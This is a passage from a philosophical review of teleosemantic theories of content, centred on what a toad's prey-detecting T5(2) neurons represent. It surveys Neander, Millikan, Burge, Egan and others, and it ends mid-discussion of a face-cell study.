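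Neander can reply that her notion of information is causal and that the second clause excludes the light, however accurately the cells track it. That seems fair, but it weakens one of her arguments against *food*. She cannot reject *food* merely because the cells track it less well than they track shape, since they track shape no better than light.

Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) offers a harder case for Neander. In Garson's retelling, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The hidden property, richness in potassium, causes the visible one, so the toad's visual system responds to richness in potassium by responding to red. This satisfies both clauses, so the toad's state represents a potassium-rich snack. But Neander had insisted that perceptual states represent surface properties.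 She would have to change the theory or accept that they sometimes represent hidden ones.

Real toads might raise the same difficulty. A millipede's being a crawling animal, unlike its nutritional value, arguably helps to explain why it is elongated and moves lengthwise, and the same is true of worms and woodlice. Being a small crawling animal may therefore be a cause of the toad's response that lies behind the visible features, as potassium lies behind the red. If it satisfies the first clause, then under the second clause the toad represents *small crawling animal* rather than *elongated object moving lengthwise*, and it misrepresents the cardboard. Neander would presumably say that the toad responds to a crawling animal in virtue of its shape, not its being an animal. But the toad also responds to the shape only in virtue of the light, so she needs to explain why this reasoning counts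 against the animal and not against the shape.

Schulte keeps the first clause and replaces the second with three conditions. The state must come from a *constancy mechanism*, which tracks a stable property of an object despite large changes in the sensory input. The content must be the most *natural* of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most *immediate* of them. The toad seems to meet the constancy condition, since T5(2) cells in freely moving toads respond to an object's real size. Many different retinal images can therefore produce the same firing, and only the object is a single, non-disjunctive cause of it. For the imaginary insects, the immediacy condition implies that the content is red rather than potassium.

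Garson thinks Dretske had already done better than Schulte. He says Schulte's argument for constancy mechanisms works equally well for any mechanism that turns various inputs into one state, such as the one that lets a kangaroo rat detect a rattlesnake by either sight or sound. He calls the naturalness condition ad hoc because Schulte stipulates that contents should not be disjunctive. Dretske, by contrast, pointed to animals that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. Garson also denies that the potassium example raises a problem about distance. Being red and being rich in potassium are properties of the same insect, so he groups the choice between them with the dispute over *food* and *worm-like shape*.

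He is probably right about the classification, but that makes the potassium case a bigger problem for Neander. She presented her theory as settling the dispute about properties in favour of visible ones, and it doesn't do so in this case. Schulte's immediacy condition would restore the result she wanted, but it does this by giving priority to nearer properties, and Millikan would want to know why they should have it.

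### Motion and distance

The first clause requires that whatever a perceptual state represents can help cause it. E. J. Green argued in 2017 that this gives the wrong content for motion. When you watch a ball roll, your visual experience seems to represent one thing moving from one region to the next. On Neander's account of causal relevance, Green claims, it represents only that something is in the first region and then that something is in the second, which would also be true if two different balls appeared in turn.

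The content Neander attributes to the toad includes movement, so the objection applies to her main example. For the toad, however, the weaker content may be acceptable. Ewert found that toads responded the same way whether a strip moved smoothly or in steps, which suggests that they do not need continuous movement. A defender of Neander could say that T5(2) firing represents an elongated thing at one place and then at the next place along its axis. This reply is harder to defend for people, who seem to see that it is the same ball throughout.

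Ganson's 2021 objection concerns how the visual system estimates distance. It does so partly from cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection to it. Suppose that rounded outlines in an animal's surroundings usually belong to nearby objects. The animal could use roundness as a cue to nearness, even though being near does not make anything round. On Neander's theory, the resulting state could not represent nearness, because nearness played no part in causing it.

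This seems to me the most damaging objection to the causal requirement, because the obvious repair would weaken Neander's case that the toad's perception doesn't represent food. She could relax the first clause so that a reliable correlation is enough. But worm-like shapes correlate with food in a toad's garden just as roundness correlates with nearness in the example. If a correlation is enough for a perceptual state to represent distance, she needs another reason to exclude food. She could instead deny that such states represent distance, but vision scientists routinely say that they do, and she had appealed to vision science in support of her theory.

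### Properties no ancestor met

The theory's reliance on past selection raises a further difficulty. People and other animals can presumably perceive shades, sounds and speeds that none of their ancestors encountered. If selection can favour a system only for responses that ancestral systems actually made, it is unclear how a response to something new could have any content.

Neander's solution in the book is that selection can favour a system for a whole pattern of responses at once. Colours, for instance, form a range in which some are more alike than others, and so do the inner states that represent them. If the system has the function of producing states whose similarities and differences mirror those of the colours, a state can represent a shade that no ancestor saw, because it lies between states for more familiar shades. She calls this mirroring *second-order similarity*. As a rough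 answer to what makes a state a representation at all, she suggests that a representational system is one that evolved to mirror the world in this way.

Hundertmark (2021), in *Explaining How to Perceive the New*, argues that second-order similarity leaves the new contents undetermined. His toy visual system responds to light of wavelength *x*, in nanometres, by firing at a rate of

*x*² / 20,000

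impulses per second. A second rule agrees with this one except between 450 and 612.5 nanometres, where the rate is

2.0697√*x* − 33.78.

If no ancestor met light in that middle range, the history of selection fits both rules. At 600 nanometres, the first rule gives 18 impulses per second and the second about 16.9. A rate of 16.9 would therefore mean 600 nanometres on the second rule but about 582 on the first. Second-order similarity does not decide between the rules if it requires only that the order be the same, because longer wavelengths produce faster firing on both. Requiring equal spacing would exclude both rules, since neither is linear.

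Mendelovici and Bourget raise the same problem with an imaginary acceleration detector that has five possible states, two of which never occurred in any ancestor. Neander allows the spacing between states to differ from the spacing between the accelerations they represent, so several assignments of content to those two states fit the detector's history equally well.

Hundertmark's own solution keeps selected functions but redefines a function as the manifestation of a disposition that made a difference to evolutionary success. A heart beats faster or slower depending on the signals it receives, and a particular rate can be a malfunction even if no heart has ever received exactly those signals. In the same way, a general disposition that served an animal's ancestors could set the standard for a response that none of them made.

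The cardboard strip does not raise this problem, although no ancestral toad can have seen cardboard. On Neander's theory, T5(2) cells respond to the strip's shape and movement, which toads had long encountered in millipedes and worms.

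## Attempts to combine or replace the two answers, 1993 to 2024

The content Neander attributes to the toad's representation explains why the toad snaps at cardboard, and the content Millikan attributes explains why snapping usually gets it a meal. It mattered to the toad's ancestors both that prey looked like a worm and that it was edible, so an obvious compromise is to include both in the content. Nicholas Agar proposed this for the frog in "What Do Frogs Really Believe?" (1993), taking the frog's signal to mean *small, dark, moving food*.

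Such a signal is false when a pellet triggers it, as it is on Millikan's theory, because a pellet is not food. But the signal's content also includes the features the frog's visual system responds to, which Schulte had criticised Millikan for leaving out.

If a theory combines several candidate contents, it is hard to say where to stop adding them. Artiga objects to theories that include every candidate at once, and cites Agar's as an example. He finds it implausible that a dragonfly's brain represents everything about mosquitoes that helped its ancestors. He borrows Neander's comparison with a theory on which every mental state means *today is Tuesday*, which would leave no content indeterminate but would still be terrible.

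This objection is less damaging to a short list like Agar's than to a theory that includes everything. But Agar needs a reason to include smallness and darkness and to exclude freedom from infection. The natural reason is that the frog can detect the first two but not the third. The frog cannot detect food value either, so Agar needs a different reason for including *food*.

### The kind of animal behind the features

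Small size, movement and food value went together in the frog's pond because the things that had them were mostly insects. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013), Martínez suggests that we look for what unites these properties instead of trying to choose among them.

He relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that tend to occur together, either because some of them favour the others or because an underlying process maintains them all. A species of mosquito is a plausible example, since heredity and development keep producing insects that have wings, small bodies and the same nutrients. In Artiga's summary, Martínez finds the content in three steps:

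1. List the properties that the mechanism has the function of indicating. Roughly, these are the properties that correlated with its activity in the animal's ancestors, where the correlation helps to explain why the animal has the mechanism today.
2. Find the process that keeps these properties together.
3. Take the smallest cluster maintained by that process that includes every property on the list.

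The third step stops the content from growing too large. According to the Gaia hypothesis, the whole Earth regulates itself. If that were true, the Earth would be a single cluster, and without the third step a dragonfly might count as representing the planet.

Artiga has two objections. First, certain patterns of light on the retina also correlated with the mechanism's activity and helped the animal's ancestors, so they belong on the list too, and the resulting cluster would be a strange mixture of insect and light. Second, the theory has trouble with simple properties, because an animal can presumably represent something as red, but redness does not seem to be a cluster.

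Artiga's own theory keeps Millikan's consumer, which excludes the light, and then asks which of the remaining properties best explains why the others occur together. He applies it to neurons in the dragonfly that fire when a target 1 to 2 degrees across moves in a particular direction. They guide a flight that catches the prey about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, and that the candidates were *mosquito*, *small*, *nutritious* and *flying*. If an arrow means "partly explains why it is", then

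mosquito → small, mosquito → nutritious, mosquito → flying.

The other three do not explain one another in this way, since being small does not make anything nutritious. *Mosquito* explains the most, so it is the content. By the same reasoning, the state that sends a honeybee to a pond when the hive needs cooling has the content *water*, because being water explains why the stuff is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive.

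Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, none of which explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that this makes the content a list, *aphid or mosquito or leafhopper* and so on, which *bug* approximates fairly well. He writes that toads snap at cardboard because they falsely represent a fly, but the common toad eats worms, beetles, woodlice and millipedes, so the content of its representation should also be a list.

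But *mosquito* probably should not be among the candidates, which are supposed to be properties that we must mention to explain how the consumer succeeded. Millikan argued that the frog's signal does not mean *fly*, because a small beetle would have fed the frog just as well. If she is right, the kind of insect is not a candidate. That leaves properties such as *small* and *nutritious*. None of these explains the rest, and in such cases Artiga's rule makes all of them the content. His theory would then give the sort of combined content that he found implausible in Agar's.

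### Two contents for one cell

Collier, in a master's thesis, proposed that the firing of T5(2) cells has two separate contents, *wormy* and *prey*, because biologists have two things to explain. Marr distinguished the algorithm a visual system uses from the problem it solves. *Wormy* helps to explain the algorithm, which turns a retinal image into T5(2) firing. The problem is to catch prey, which explains why the cells are tuned to wormlike shapes.

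Collier also argues that *prey* is needed to explain behaviour. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we explain this by saying that they expect rain. The needle's position caused the expectation, but only rain makes an umbrella appropriate. Similarly, the toad's snapping is appropriate only if there is prey.

Being prey does not cause T5(2) cells to fire, so Collier replaces Neander's causal requirement with a statistical one. Firing carries information about prey if

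*P*(prey | firing) ≠ *P*(prey),

that is, if prey is more or less likely to be present when the cell fires than it is in general. Firing then represents prey if selection favoured the cells for this correlation. Selection need not favour the most accurate cells, because accuracy has costs. It favours cells whose firing coincides with prey just often enough for snapping to pay. A statistical requirement would also avoid Ganson's objection about distance.

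Collier uses a thought experiment to argue for two contents rather than the single content *wormy or prey*. Collier imagines that all the prey in the toads' past had been brown, and that some toads had detectors for brown things instead of worm-like things. Both types of toad would have caught the same number of worms, but if brown detectors took more energy to build, selection would have favoured the ordinary toads. Tracking prey and tracking worm-like shapes therefore contributed separately to fitness, which suggests they are separate functions.

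Mark Rowlands had made a similar proposal in 1997, but he attributed one content to the mechanism and the other to the whole animal. Collier sees no need to divide them this way, since a single item can have two meanings without being indeterminate. For example, "Some of the guests came" means that at least one came, and it also conveys that not all did.

It is less clear why there should be only two contents. T5(2) firing also correlates with patterns of light and with uninfected prey, and both correlations helped ancestral toads. Collier excludes the light partly by arguing that no reasonable biologist would bother to model it. This makes content depend on what interests biologists, and a biologist who studies toad parasites may well want to know whether prey is infected.

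In *Frogs recognize prey*, Withrington (2024) favours *prey* as the content and calls the theory "a causal-behavioral teleosemantics". A causal requirement like the one in Withrington's work on animal signals seems to count against *prey*, because Neander used such a requirement to exclude it. A defender of *prey* can reply that worms cause the firing and worms are prey. Neander would answer that worms cause it by being worm-shaped, so the reply works only if it is enough that the object causing the firing happens to be prey.

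### Whether there has to be one answer

Daniel Dennett doubted that there was always a fact about what a state represents. He treated beliefs and other contentful states as things we attribute to interpret an organism's behaviour, and held that if two interpretations work equally well, nothing further makes one correct. Millikan replied in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000) that what selection favoured is often vague or ambiguous, but that this indeterminacy is "local, not holistic". She thinks most natural purposes, and the contents that depend on them, are determinate within fairly narrow limits, which allows some uncertainty about exactly where *food* ends and a neighbouring content begins.

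Papineau once held that the frog's signal has no definite content. In 1998 he argued that the way a belief combines with desires to produce action fixes its content, and that animals without beliefs and desires are too simple to have states with definite contents. In a 2003 paper he added that the signal's content depends on which system we take it to belong to. A successful snap catches an insect, which fills the stomach, which puts nutrients into the blood. The signal could belong to a system for catching prey, a larger one for filling the stomach, or a still larger one for digestion, and would accordingly mean *flying insect*, *stomach filler* or *source of nutrients*.

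Papineau withdrew this argument in 2016, after coming to appreciate Neander's idea that each part has a specific function. To explain how the frog fills its stomach, we divide the work between a system that catches prey and one that swallows it. We need to mention the signal only when we go on to explain how the catching system works. So the signal is part of the catching system, and it represents what that system needs for its snap to succeed, which Papineau takes to be a flying insect in a certain direction.

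This settles which system the signal belongs to, but not how to describe that system's function. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the function is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects, since the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

Bergman defends a view close to the one Papineau gave up. He arranges the candidate contents on a scale from "low" ones, close to what triggers the signal, to "high" ones, close to what makes the response beneficial. He adopts Martínez's analysis, on which lower contents make more signals true but higher contents make true signals more valuable on average. Suppose that a frog signals 100 times, always at small dark moving things, that 90 of these are food, and that each meal is worth one unit of fitness. If the signal means *small dark moving thing*, all 100 signals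 are true, and a true signal is worth 0.9 units on average. If it means *food*, only 90 are true, but each is worth a full unit.

Philosophers disagree about which of these matters more, and therefore about which answer a successful theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, because philosophers disagree for decades about questions that may well have answers. His better argument is that each candidate corresponds to a real standard set by the history of selection. Neander and Millikan could agree on all these standards and still argue over which one to call the content. Bergman suggests calling all of them contents.

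In 2021 he supported this by comparing the frog's signal to vague words. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, but "bald" is still useful and clearly does not apply to someone with a full head of hair. The signal is similarly indeterminate only within limits, since nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters. If English had a sentence that was indeterminate between *there is a fly over there* and *there is a small dark moving thing over there*, a frog that understood it would still know where to aim.

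Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that the indeterminacy of the frog's signal is probably different from that of a word like "tall". The frog's signal fully meets the conditions for having each of several contents, whereas it is unclear for any exact height, such as 180.0 cm or 180.1 cm, whether "tall" means *at least that height*. He still holds that the frog's signal has several contents, each of which gives one respect in which it can be right or wrong. But his basic theory also allows the content *image on the retina*, which almost everyone rejects. He leaves open whether to accept this content or tighten the theory, which would require the kind of principle that Neander and Schulte were looking for.

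### Why human thoughts might be more definite

Bergman argued in 2021 that even if a frog's signal has several contents, a person's belief that there is a fly in the room need not, because beliefs have many sources and many uses. You can form this belief by seeing the fly, by hearing it or by being told, so no single stimulus can be its content. You can act on it by opening a window or covering the food, so its content can't be the condition for the success of one particular action either. All these actions normally succeed because there really is a fly.

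Bergman illustrates the first half of this with a frog that learns. It swallows some air-gun pellets, finds them unpleasant, and stops signalling at small dark things that follow the pop of the gun. If the signal meant *small dark moving thing*, the frog would now be failing to signal things it ought to signal, even though it has become better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the signal meant *fly* or *food* all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising it. Schulte pointed out to him that the content might instead change as the frog learns, and Bergman accepts that the argument may not be conclusive.

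Real toads learn too, and those fed by hand came to hunt the hand by itself, so what triggers their hunting is not completely fixed. By Bergman's reasoning, this should move the content somewhat toward *food*, though much less than in a person, because a toad still does little with the signal except hunt.

Martínez raises a harder problem for any theory that bases the content of beliefs on past success. Someone can believe that there was food inside the volcano Pinatubo while it was erupting. Nobody could have acted successfully on such a belief, so past successes may fit several accounts of what it means. Bergman is more optimistic than Martínez about excluding the unwanted accounts, but has not yet argued for this in detail.

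### Three stimuli compared

Millikan returned to the subject in "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (*Mind & Language*, 2024). Bergman associates her earlier work with *insect* and similar high contents, but cites this article as "a different take". The table below therefore covers only her original theory.

The table applies each view to a worm crawling past a toad, a worm-like strip of cardboard, and a motionless edible worm. Toads normally ignore motionless worms, which leaves no signal to assess, so the last column supposes that a T5(2) cell fires by chance while such a worm is in its receptive field. Where a philosopher wrote about frogs or dragonflies, the content is adapted to the toad.

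| View | Content | Crawling worm | Moving strip | Motionless worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | elongated thing moving lengthwise | true | true | false |
| Millikan's original theory | food | true | false | true |
| Agar | small, dark, moving food | true | false | false |
| Martínez, Artiga | the kind or kinds of animal that toads eat | true | false | true |
| Papineau in 2016, Withrington | prey | true | false | true |
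| Collier | *wormy* and *prey* | both true | only *wormy* true | only *prey* true |
| Bergman | several, from shape to food | correct | partly correct | partly correct |
| Dennett, Papineau before 2016 | no single correct content | true | no definite verdict | no definite verdict |

Agar and Millikan agree about the cardboard but disagree about the motionless worm. The worm also reverses the usual positions of Neander and Millikan. If a toad snaps at the motionless worm and gets a meal, its signal is false on Neander's theory but true by luck on Millikan's.

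## Whether the toad represents anything at all, 2010 to 2025

Neander, Millikan and most of the philosophers who tried to combine or replace their theories assumed that the firing of a toad's T5(2) cells represents something. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that theories of this kind imply representations in far too many places. Egan goes further and argues that scientists can explain how a toad recognises prey without attributing any content to its cells. If the cells have no content, then *food* and *worm-like shape* are both wrong as accounts of what they represent.

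### Burge's objection

Burge assumes that we should attribute representations to a system only if doing so helps to explain something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theories attribute representations much more freely. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing, including plants and bacteria, has representations.

Dretske's magnetic bacteria illustrate Burge's worry. Someone who knows how their magnets work can predict where a bacterium will swim, even when an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby. It seems to add nothing to say that the bacterium has a state that is true when the water ahead is low in oxygen. De Sá Pereira explains in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (2023) that, in Burge's terms, the bacterium merely *registers information*. Its state correlates with a condition and may have the biological function of doing so, but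 the state is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Burge also thinks that being accurate and performing a biological function are different kinds of success. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". Suppose an antelope flees from ten rustles in the grass, and a leopard caused only one of them. The false alarms did the antelope little harm, and selection may have favoured fleeing from every rustle. If the antelope's state represents a leopard, it was wrong nine times without failing to perform its function.

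Millikan can accept this description, because on her theory most signals of a given type can be false without any malfunction. De Sá Pereira finds this unconvincing, partly because the usual example is the alarm call of vervet monkeys, and a call may not represent things the way perception does. He prefers the example of a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger must track the deer as the distance and light change. It catches its prey only about once in five attempts, but de Sá Pereira argues that it could hardly succeed at all if it did not represent the deer accurately.

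The tiger example shows that accuracy is useful to a hunter. Burge can agree, since he says in the interview that perceptual states help animals get things done. But he denies that accuracy *consists* in performing a function, and an example in which accuracy and performing a function go together does not refute him.

### Size constancy in toads and mantises

Burge thinks that perception represents things, but only where there are *perceptual constancies*. A review of his book *Origins of Objectivity*, which has the same title as the book, quotes his definition of these as capacities to represent something as the same "despite significant variations in proximal stimulation". Proximal stimulation is whatever reaches the sense organs, such as the light on the retina. People have colour constancy, for example, because they can see that a wall is white in both sunshine and shade.

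The constancy that matters most for the toad is size constancy. An object of length *s* at distance *d* takes up a visual angle θ, where

tan(θ/2) = *s* / 2*d*.

A 20 mm strip at a distance of 140 mm and a 10 mm strip at 70 mm both span about 8 degrees of the visual field, so their images on the retina are the same length. An animal can treat them differently by size only if it takes distance into account.

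Common toads do this, and so do the T5(2) cells in freely moving toads. Toads can also judge the same distance from quite different signals. A toad using one eye judges distance as accurately as a toad using both. Drugs that act on the eye's focusing make accurate judgement impossible for a toad using one eye, but have no significant effect on a toad using both.

This ability may take time to develop. About two weeks after metamorphosis, midwife toads judge the size of prey mainly by visual angle. About six months later, they can judge its real size. On Burge's criterion, the younger animals may only register information about size, and the older ones perceive it.

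Praying mantises are a useful contrast because they hunt by sight and judge distance by comparing the images in their two eyes. *Small or far away* (2016) describes an experiment in which mantises struck at simulated prey. At a simulated distance of 2.5 cm, they struck most often at targets 11.25 degrees across, which corresponds to an object about 5 mm wide. At 3.75 cm and 5.63 cm, they preferred targets of 25.31 degrees, which corresponds to widths of about 17 mm and 25 mm. If they had size constancy, they would have preferred smaller angles at greater distances. *A computational model of stereoscopic prey capture in praying mantises* (2022) accounts for these results surprisingly well with a single model neuron tuned to both visual angle and the difference between the eyes' images.

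So an animal can catch prey without size constancy, which the toad has and the mantis seems to lack. Burge's criterion therefore requires more than the ability to catch prey. If we say that the toad represents an object's size, we can explain why its choice stays the same while the image on its retina grows and shrinks.

It is less clear whether the criterion supports the rest of the content that Neander attributes to the toad. A strip eight times as long as it is wide has a retinal image with roughly those proportions at any distance, if the toad sees it from the same angle. The toad could therefore tell worms from antiworms by the proportions of the image alone. To show that toads have constancy for *shape*, an experimenter would have to tilt the strip away from the toad, shortening its image, and see whether the toad still treated it as the same worm.

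Burge adds in the interview that an animal can perceive only what it can discriminate. He also denies that a property belongs to the content of perception just because biologists mention it when they explain how animals eat or mate. A toad cannot tell food from cardboard of the right shape, so by this standard the content of its perception is closer to what Neander proposes than to what Millikan proposes. But Burge would not accept Neander's reasons, because he thinks that psychologists explain perception successfully in terms of representation and that philosophers do not need to justify the notion by reducing it to biology.

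### Replies to Burge

Some teleosemanticists accept that very simple organisms have representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Artiga defends a view as liberal as Millikan's and accuses Burge of begging the question for assuming that such representations would explain nothing. Shea defends a more moderate version.

Others think that teleosemantics can adopt Burge's restriction. Schulte proposed in 2015 that a sensory system produces representations only if it has constancy mechanisms, which he describes without using the notion of representation. Functions can then determine what the representations are about. This would help Neander explain why a toad's T5(2) firing is a representation and the insulin from its pancreas is not, which her theory of content left open.

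Patrick Butlin proposed a different restriction in 2020, that representation requires an *active consumer*, in which one process generates behaviour and a separate process coordinates that behaviour with conditions in the environment. This is harder to apply to the toad, because activity in its tectum seems both to trigger a turn and to determine its direction.

Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, question whether constancies mark the right boundary. They trace the idea to a problem about vision. The image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced it. The visual system has to narrow these down using assumptions that are usually true, such as that the brightest surface in view is white. A false assumption produces an illusion. It is therefore natural to say that the visual system constructs something that can be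 accurate or inaccurate.

But some constancies do not involve assumptions of this kind. A fruit fly turns to follow the movement of its surroundings. Turning left makes the scene appear to move right, so the fly would be paralysed if it could not tell its own movement from that of its surroundings. It can plausibly do so by using signals from its own motor commands. Burge regards similar cases as computation without representation, and Ganson and colleagues object that he has no principled reason to exclude them from the genuine constancies.

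The toad's size constancy may be a case of the same kind. If focusing or comparing the two eyes' images gives the toad the distance *d*, geometry gives it the size:

*s* = 2*d* tan(θ/2).

No guesswork is needed at that stage. Whether the toad relies on assumptions depends on how its brain arrives at *d*, so evidence of size constancy alone does not show that its visual system faces the problem that led Burge to speak of accuracy.

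Ganson and colleagues also argue that an animal can have constancies even though the content of its states explains nothing about what it does. They borrow a test from Dretske. A rat that has found treats near white walls learns to head for white walls, and it would stop if the treats stopped, so what white indicates to the rat affects its behaviour. The bacterium *E. coli* would keep responding to its sensory states in the same way even if a change in its surroundings altered what they indicated. An instinctive response in an animal with excellent size constancy could be equally rigid.

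On Dretske's test, toads fall somewhere between the rat and the bacterium. They prefer worms before their first meal, so this preference does not depend on what worm-like shapes have indicated in their own lives. But hand-fed toads learned to hunt the hand. The test therefore suggests that content helps to explain the behaviour of some trained toads, but not the first snap of a newly metamorphosed one. Burge would reject the test because he thinks this kind of learning already requires an animal to represent things.

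### Neander's argument from scientific practice

Neander agrees with Burge that philosophers should look at how successful sciences explain perception. But she thinks that those explanations support teleosemantics, and she makes the case in the fourth chapter of *A Mark of the Mental*. Egan reconstructs the argument in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*:

1. Physiologists and neurophysiologists explain how bodies and brains work by analysing them into parts, and a notion of *normal-proper function* is central to these analyses.
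2. The brain's normal-proper functions include cognitive functions.
3. The same notion of function is central to the way cognitive scientists explain cognition.
4. The mainstream branches of cognitive science assume that cognition involves processing information.
5. The information in question is natural information, which cannot be false.
6. Cognitive science posits states that are about something and can be wrong about it. Normal-proper functions supply the standard of correctness, and natural information supplies what the states are about.

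Neander concludes that current explanations of cognition support informational teleosemantics. Her term "normal-proper function" refers to the kind of function that lets biologists distinguish normal from abnormal functioning, and what a part is for from what it merely happens to do. Selected functions are one kind of normal-proper function, and she thinks they are the kind these sciences rely on.

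The sixth premise combines natural information and function, neither of which is enough for representation on its own. Natural information cannot be false, and a pancreas has functions but need not represent anything. But a state with the function of carrying information can be wrong. On Neander's theory, T5(2) firing is wrong in this way in toads with pretectal damage.

### Egan's alternative

Egan thinks Neander wins the argument against other teleosemanticists about the toad, because *food* and *prey* only loosely match what T5(2) cells respond to. But she rejects the third and sixth premises. She argues that cognitive scientists explain a capacity by identifying a mathematical function that the brain computes and showing how computing it helps in the animal's normal surroundings.

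One theory of reaching, for example, holds that the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. Suppose that your hand is 10 cm to the right of your nose and 20 cm in front of it, and that a cup is 25 cm to the right and 50 cm in front. Then

(25, 50) − (10, 20) = (15, 30),

so your hand has to move 15 cm to the right and 30 cm forward. Charles Gallistel's theory of how desert ants find their nests also relies on computing a displacement. The mathematics is the same whatever the system uses it for, and Egan counts this as an advantage, because it lets a theorist predict what the system will do in situations that nobody has yet observed.

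A complete explanation of why the animal succeeds needs facts about its surroundings as well as mathematics. In Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of a moving object, the visual system takes three views of four points that do not lie in one plane and computes the only rigid arrangement that fits them. This gives the correct shape only because most objects around us are rigid. Egan accepts that the explanation needs such facts, but she denies that it needs any about evolution.

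Egan's adding device, which makes a mistake if it gives 99 for 57 plus 43, shows how a system can be wrong without having a history of selection. The rule for addition would apply equally to an adder that formed by accident. Egan is willing to say that the device *misrepresents* the sum, but she denies that the explanation also needs states that represent things in the world.

Egan applies the same reasoning to the toad. To explain how it recognises prey, a physiologist has to find the cells that play the appropriate role and specify exactly what makes them fire. Both tasks concern the cells as they are now. Neander points out that selection adapted the toad's pathways to certain stimuli, and that growth and learning then calibrated them. Egan thinks this is almost certainly true but adds nothing to the explanation. Physiologists can't tell what T5(2) cells have the function of responding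 to until they have worked out what the cells do respond to, and by then they have essentially explained how the toad recognises prey.

This is why she regards content as only a *gloss*. Content makes it easier to talk about errors and to compare toads with people, but a physiologist could say everything more directly without it.

Ewert's experiments support much of this. He and his colleagues worked out the cells' sensitivities with strips of cardboard and electrodes, and did not need to know how toads evolved. But it is harder for Egan to say when a system has made a mistake. A device that gives 99 for 57 plus 43 is a faulty adder, but it also perfectly computes another function, which matches addition except for that pair of numbers. We need some reason to judge the device by addition rather than by the other function.

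The same question arises for a damaged toad. Without inhibition from the pretectal thalamus, the firing of its T5(2) neurons depends on excitation alone. We can say that the damaged circuit does the subtraction badly, or that it correctly does something simpler. The circuit's present causal role fits both descriptions, so if the toad is making a mistake, something other than that role must determine which computation the circuit should perform.

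Selection could set the standard for what counts as a mistake by a damaged toad's brain, as Neander would say. But the standard could also be what most toads' brains do, what this toad's brain did before the damage, or the computation that explains how healthy toads catch prey. Egan uses the last of these when she starts from a system's success at a task, but she still has to explain why a damaged system counts as attempting the same computation. The third premise is unsupported until Neander shows that cognitive scientists rely on selection, rather than one of these other standards, when they identify mistakes.

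### Whether a useful gloss can be false

Neander (2015) had already criticised the idea that content is only a gloss. Her paper, *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, grew out of her comments on a talk by Egan. In it she describes *content pragmatism* as the view that mental content is not real, but that scientists should still attribute it because doing so is useful. On this view, which content they should attribute depends on what they want to explain. Neander argues that the position is unstable and becomes one of three others when we ask for more detail.

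Neander begins with the scientists' aims. An aim is itself a mental state with content, since aiming to explain vision is different from aiming to explain recessions. If content depends on aims, the pragmatist has left the content of those aims unexplained. Neander thinks this looks a lot like *dualism* about content, the view that content is a basic feature of the world that nothing else explains.

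A pragmatist can avoid this by treating only the contents that cognitive science attributes as a gloss, while accepting that people really have aims. Neander allows this, but points out that the pragmatist then needs an account of what people's thoughts are about. That is fair, though it does not count against what Egan says about the toad. It matters more for the hope that an account of toads will help to explain human thought.

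Neander then asks whether attributing content will still be useful in the long run, all things considered. If not, scientists should eventually stop doing it, and the pragmatist is a patient *eliminativist*. If so, Neander doubts that content can be unreal, because it is hard to see why something unreal would keep explaining things. The pragmatist would then have to join the *naturalists*, who think content is real and depends on facts that do not themselves involve content.

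The last step is the weakest. Physicists will probably always find it useful to treat a planet as if all its mass were at a single point, though no planet is like that. Egan suggested in reply to Neander's comments that attributions of content might be idealisations of this kind. Neander acknowledged that this could make content pragmatism a distinct position, but thought that it needed more development. An idealisation usually simplifies something real, as the single point simplifies a planet spread out in space. Egan would have to explain what the idealised content of a toad's cells simplifies, and she might answer that it is their pattern of responses.

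Neander also considers the suggestion that what the toad represents depends on what we want to explain. An ecologist might attribute the content *prey* to describe the toad's place in a food web, a student of adaptation might attribute *toad food*, and a vision scientist might attribute *worm-like*. Neander replies that only the vision scientist needs to attribute any content to the toad. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads eat, but doesn't need to assume that the toad has that concept.

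Adding a location or a motor instruction to the content doesn't create a conflict either, because the toad could be right about the shape but wrong about the location.

Neander admits that different methods of explaining the same ability could conflict. Psychologists in the Gibsonian tradition might attribute *edible* where those who study information processing attribute *worm-like*. She prefers the information-processing approach, but argues that even if both methods were equally good, we could conclude that the state really has one content relative to each method. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that content is unreal because it is relative, but it does not answer Egan's later argument that even the single content Neander prefers adds nothing to a causal explanation.

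### What the rest of the brain can decode

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to answer that argument on Egan's own terms. Egan allows content into a scientific explanation only if scientists use it to distinguish kinds of state and something other than their convenience determines that content. Heemskerk thinks that a 2017 study of macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions.

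Chang and Tsao described faces with 50 numbers. Half of them measured shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half measured appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. The researchers found that a face cell's response roughly follows a *dot product*:

*r* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₅₀*f*₅₀,

where the *f*s describe the face and the *a*s describe how strongly the cell responds to each feature. In a simplified version with one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 2). A shape cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3, and an appearance cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 2.

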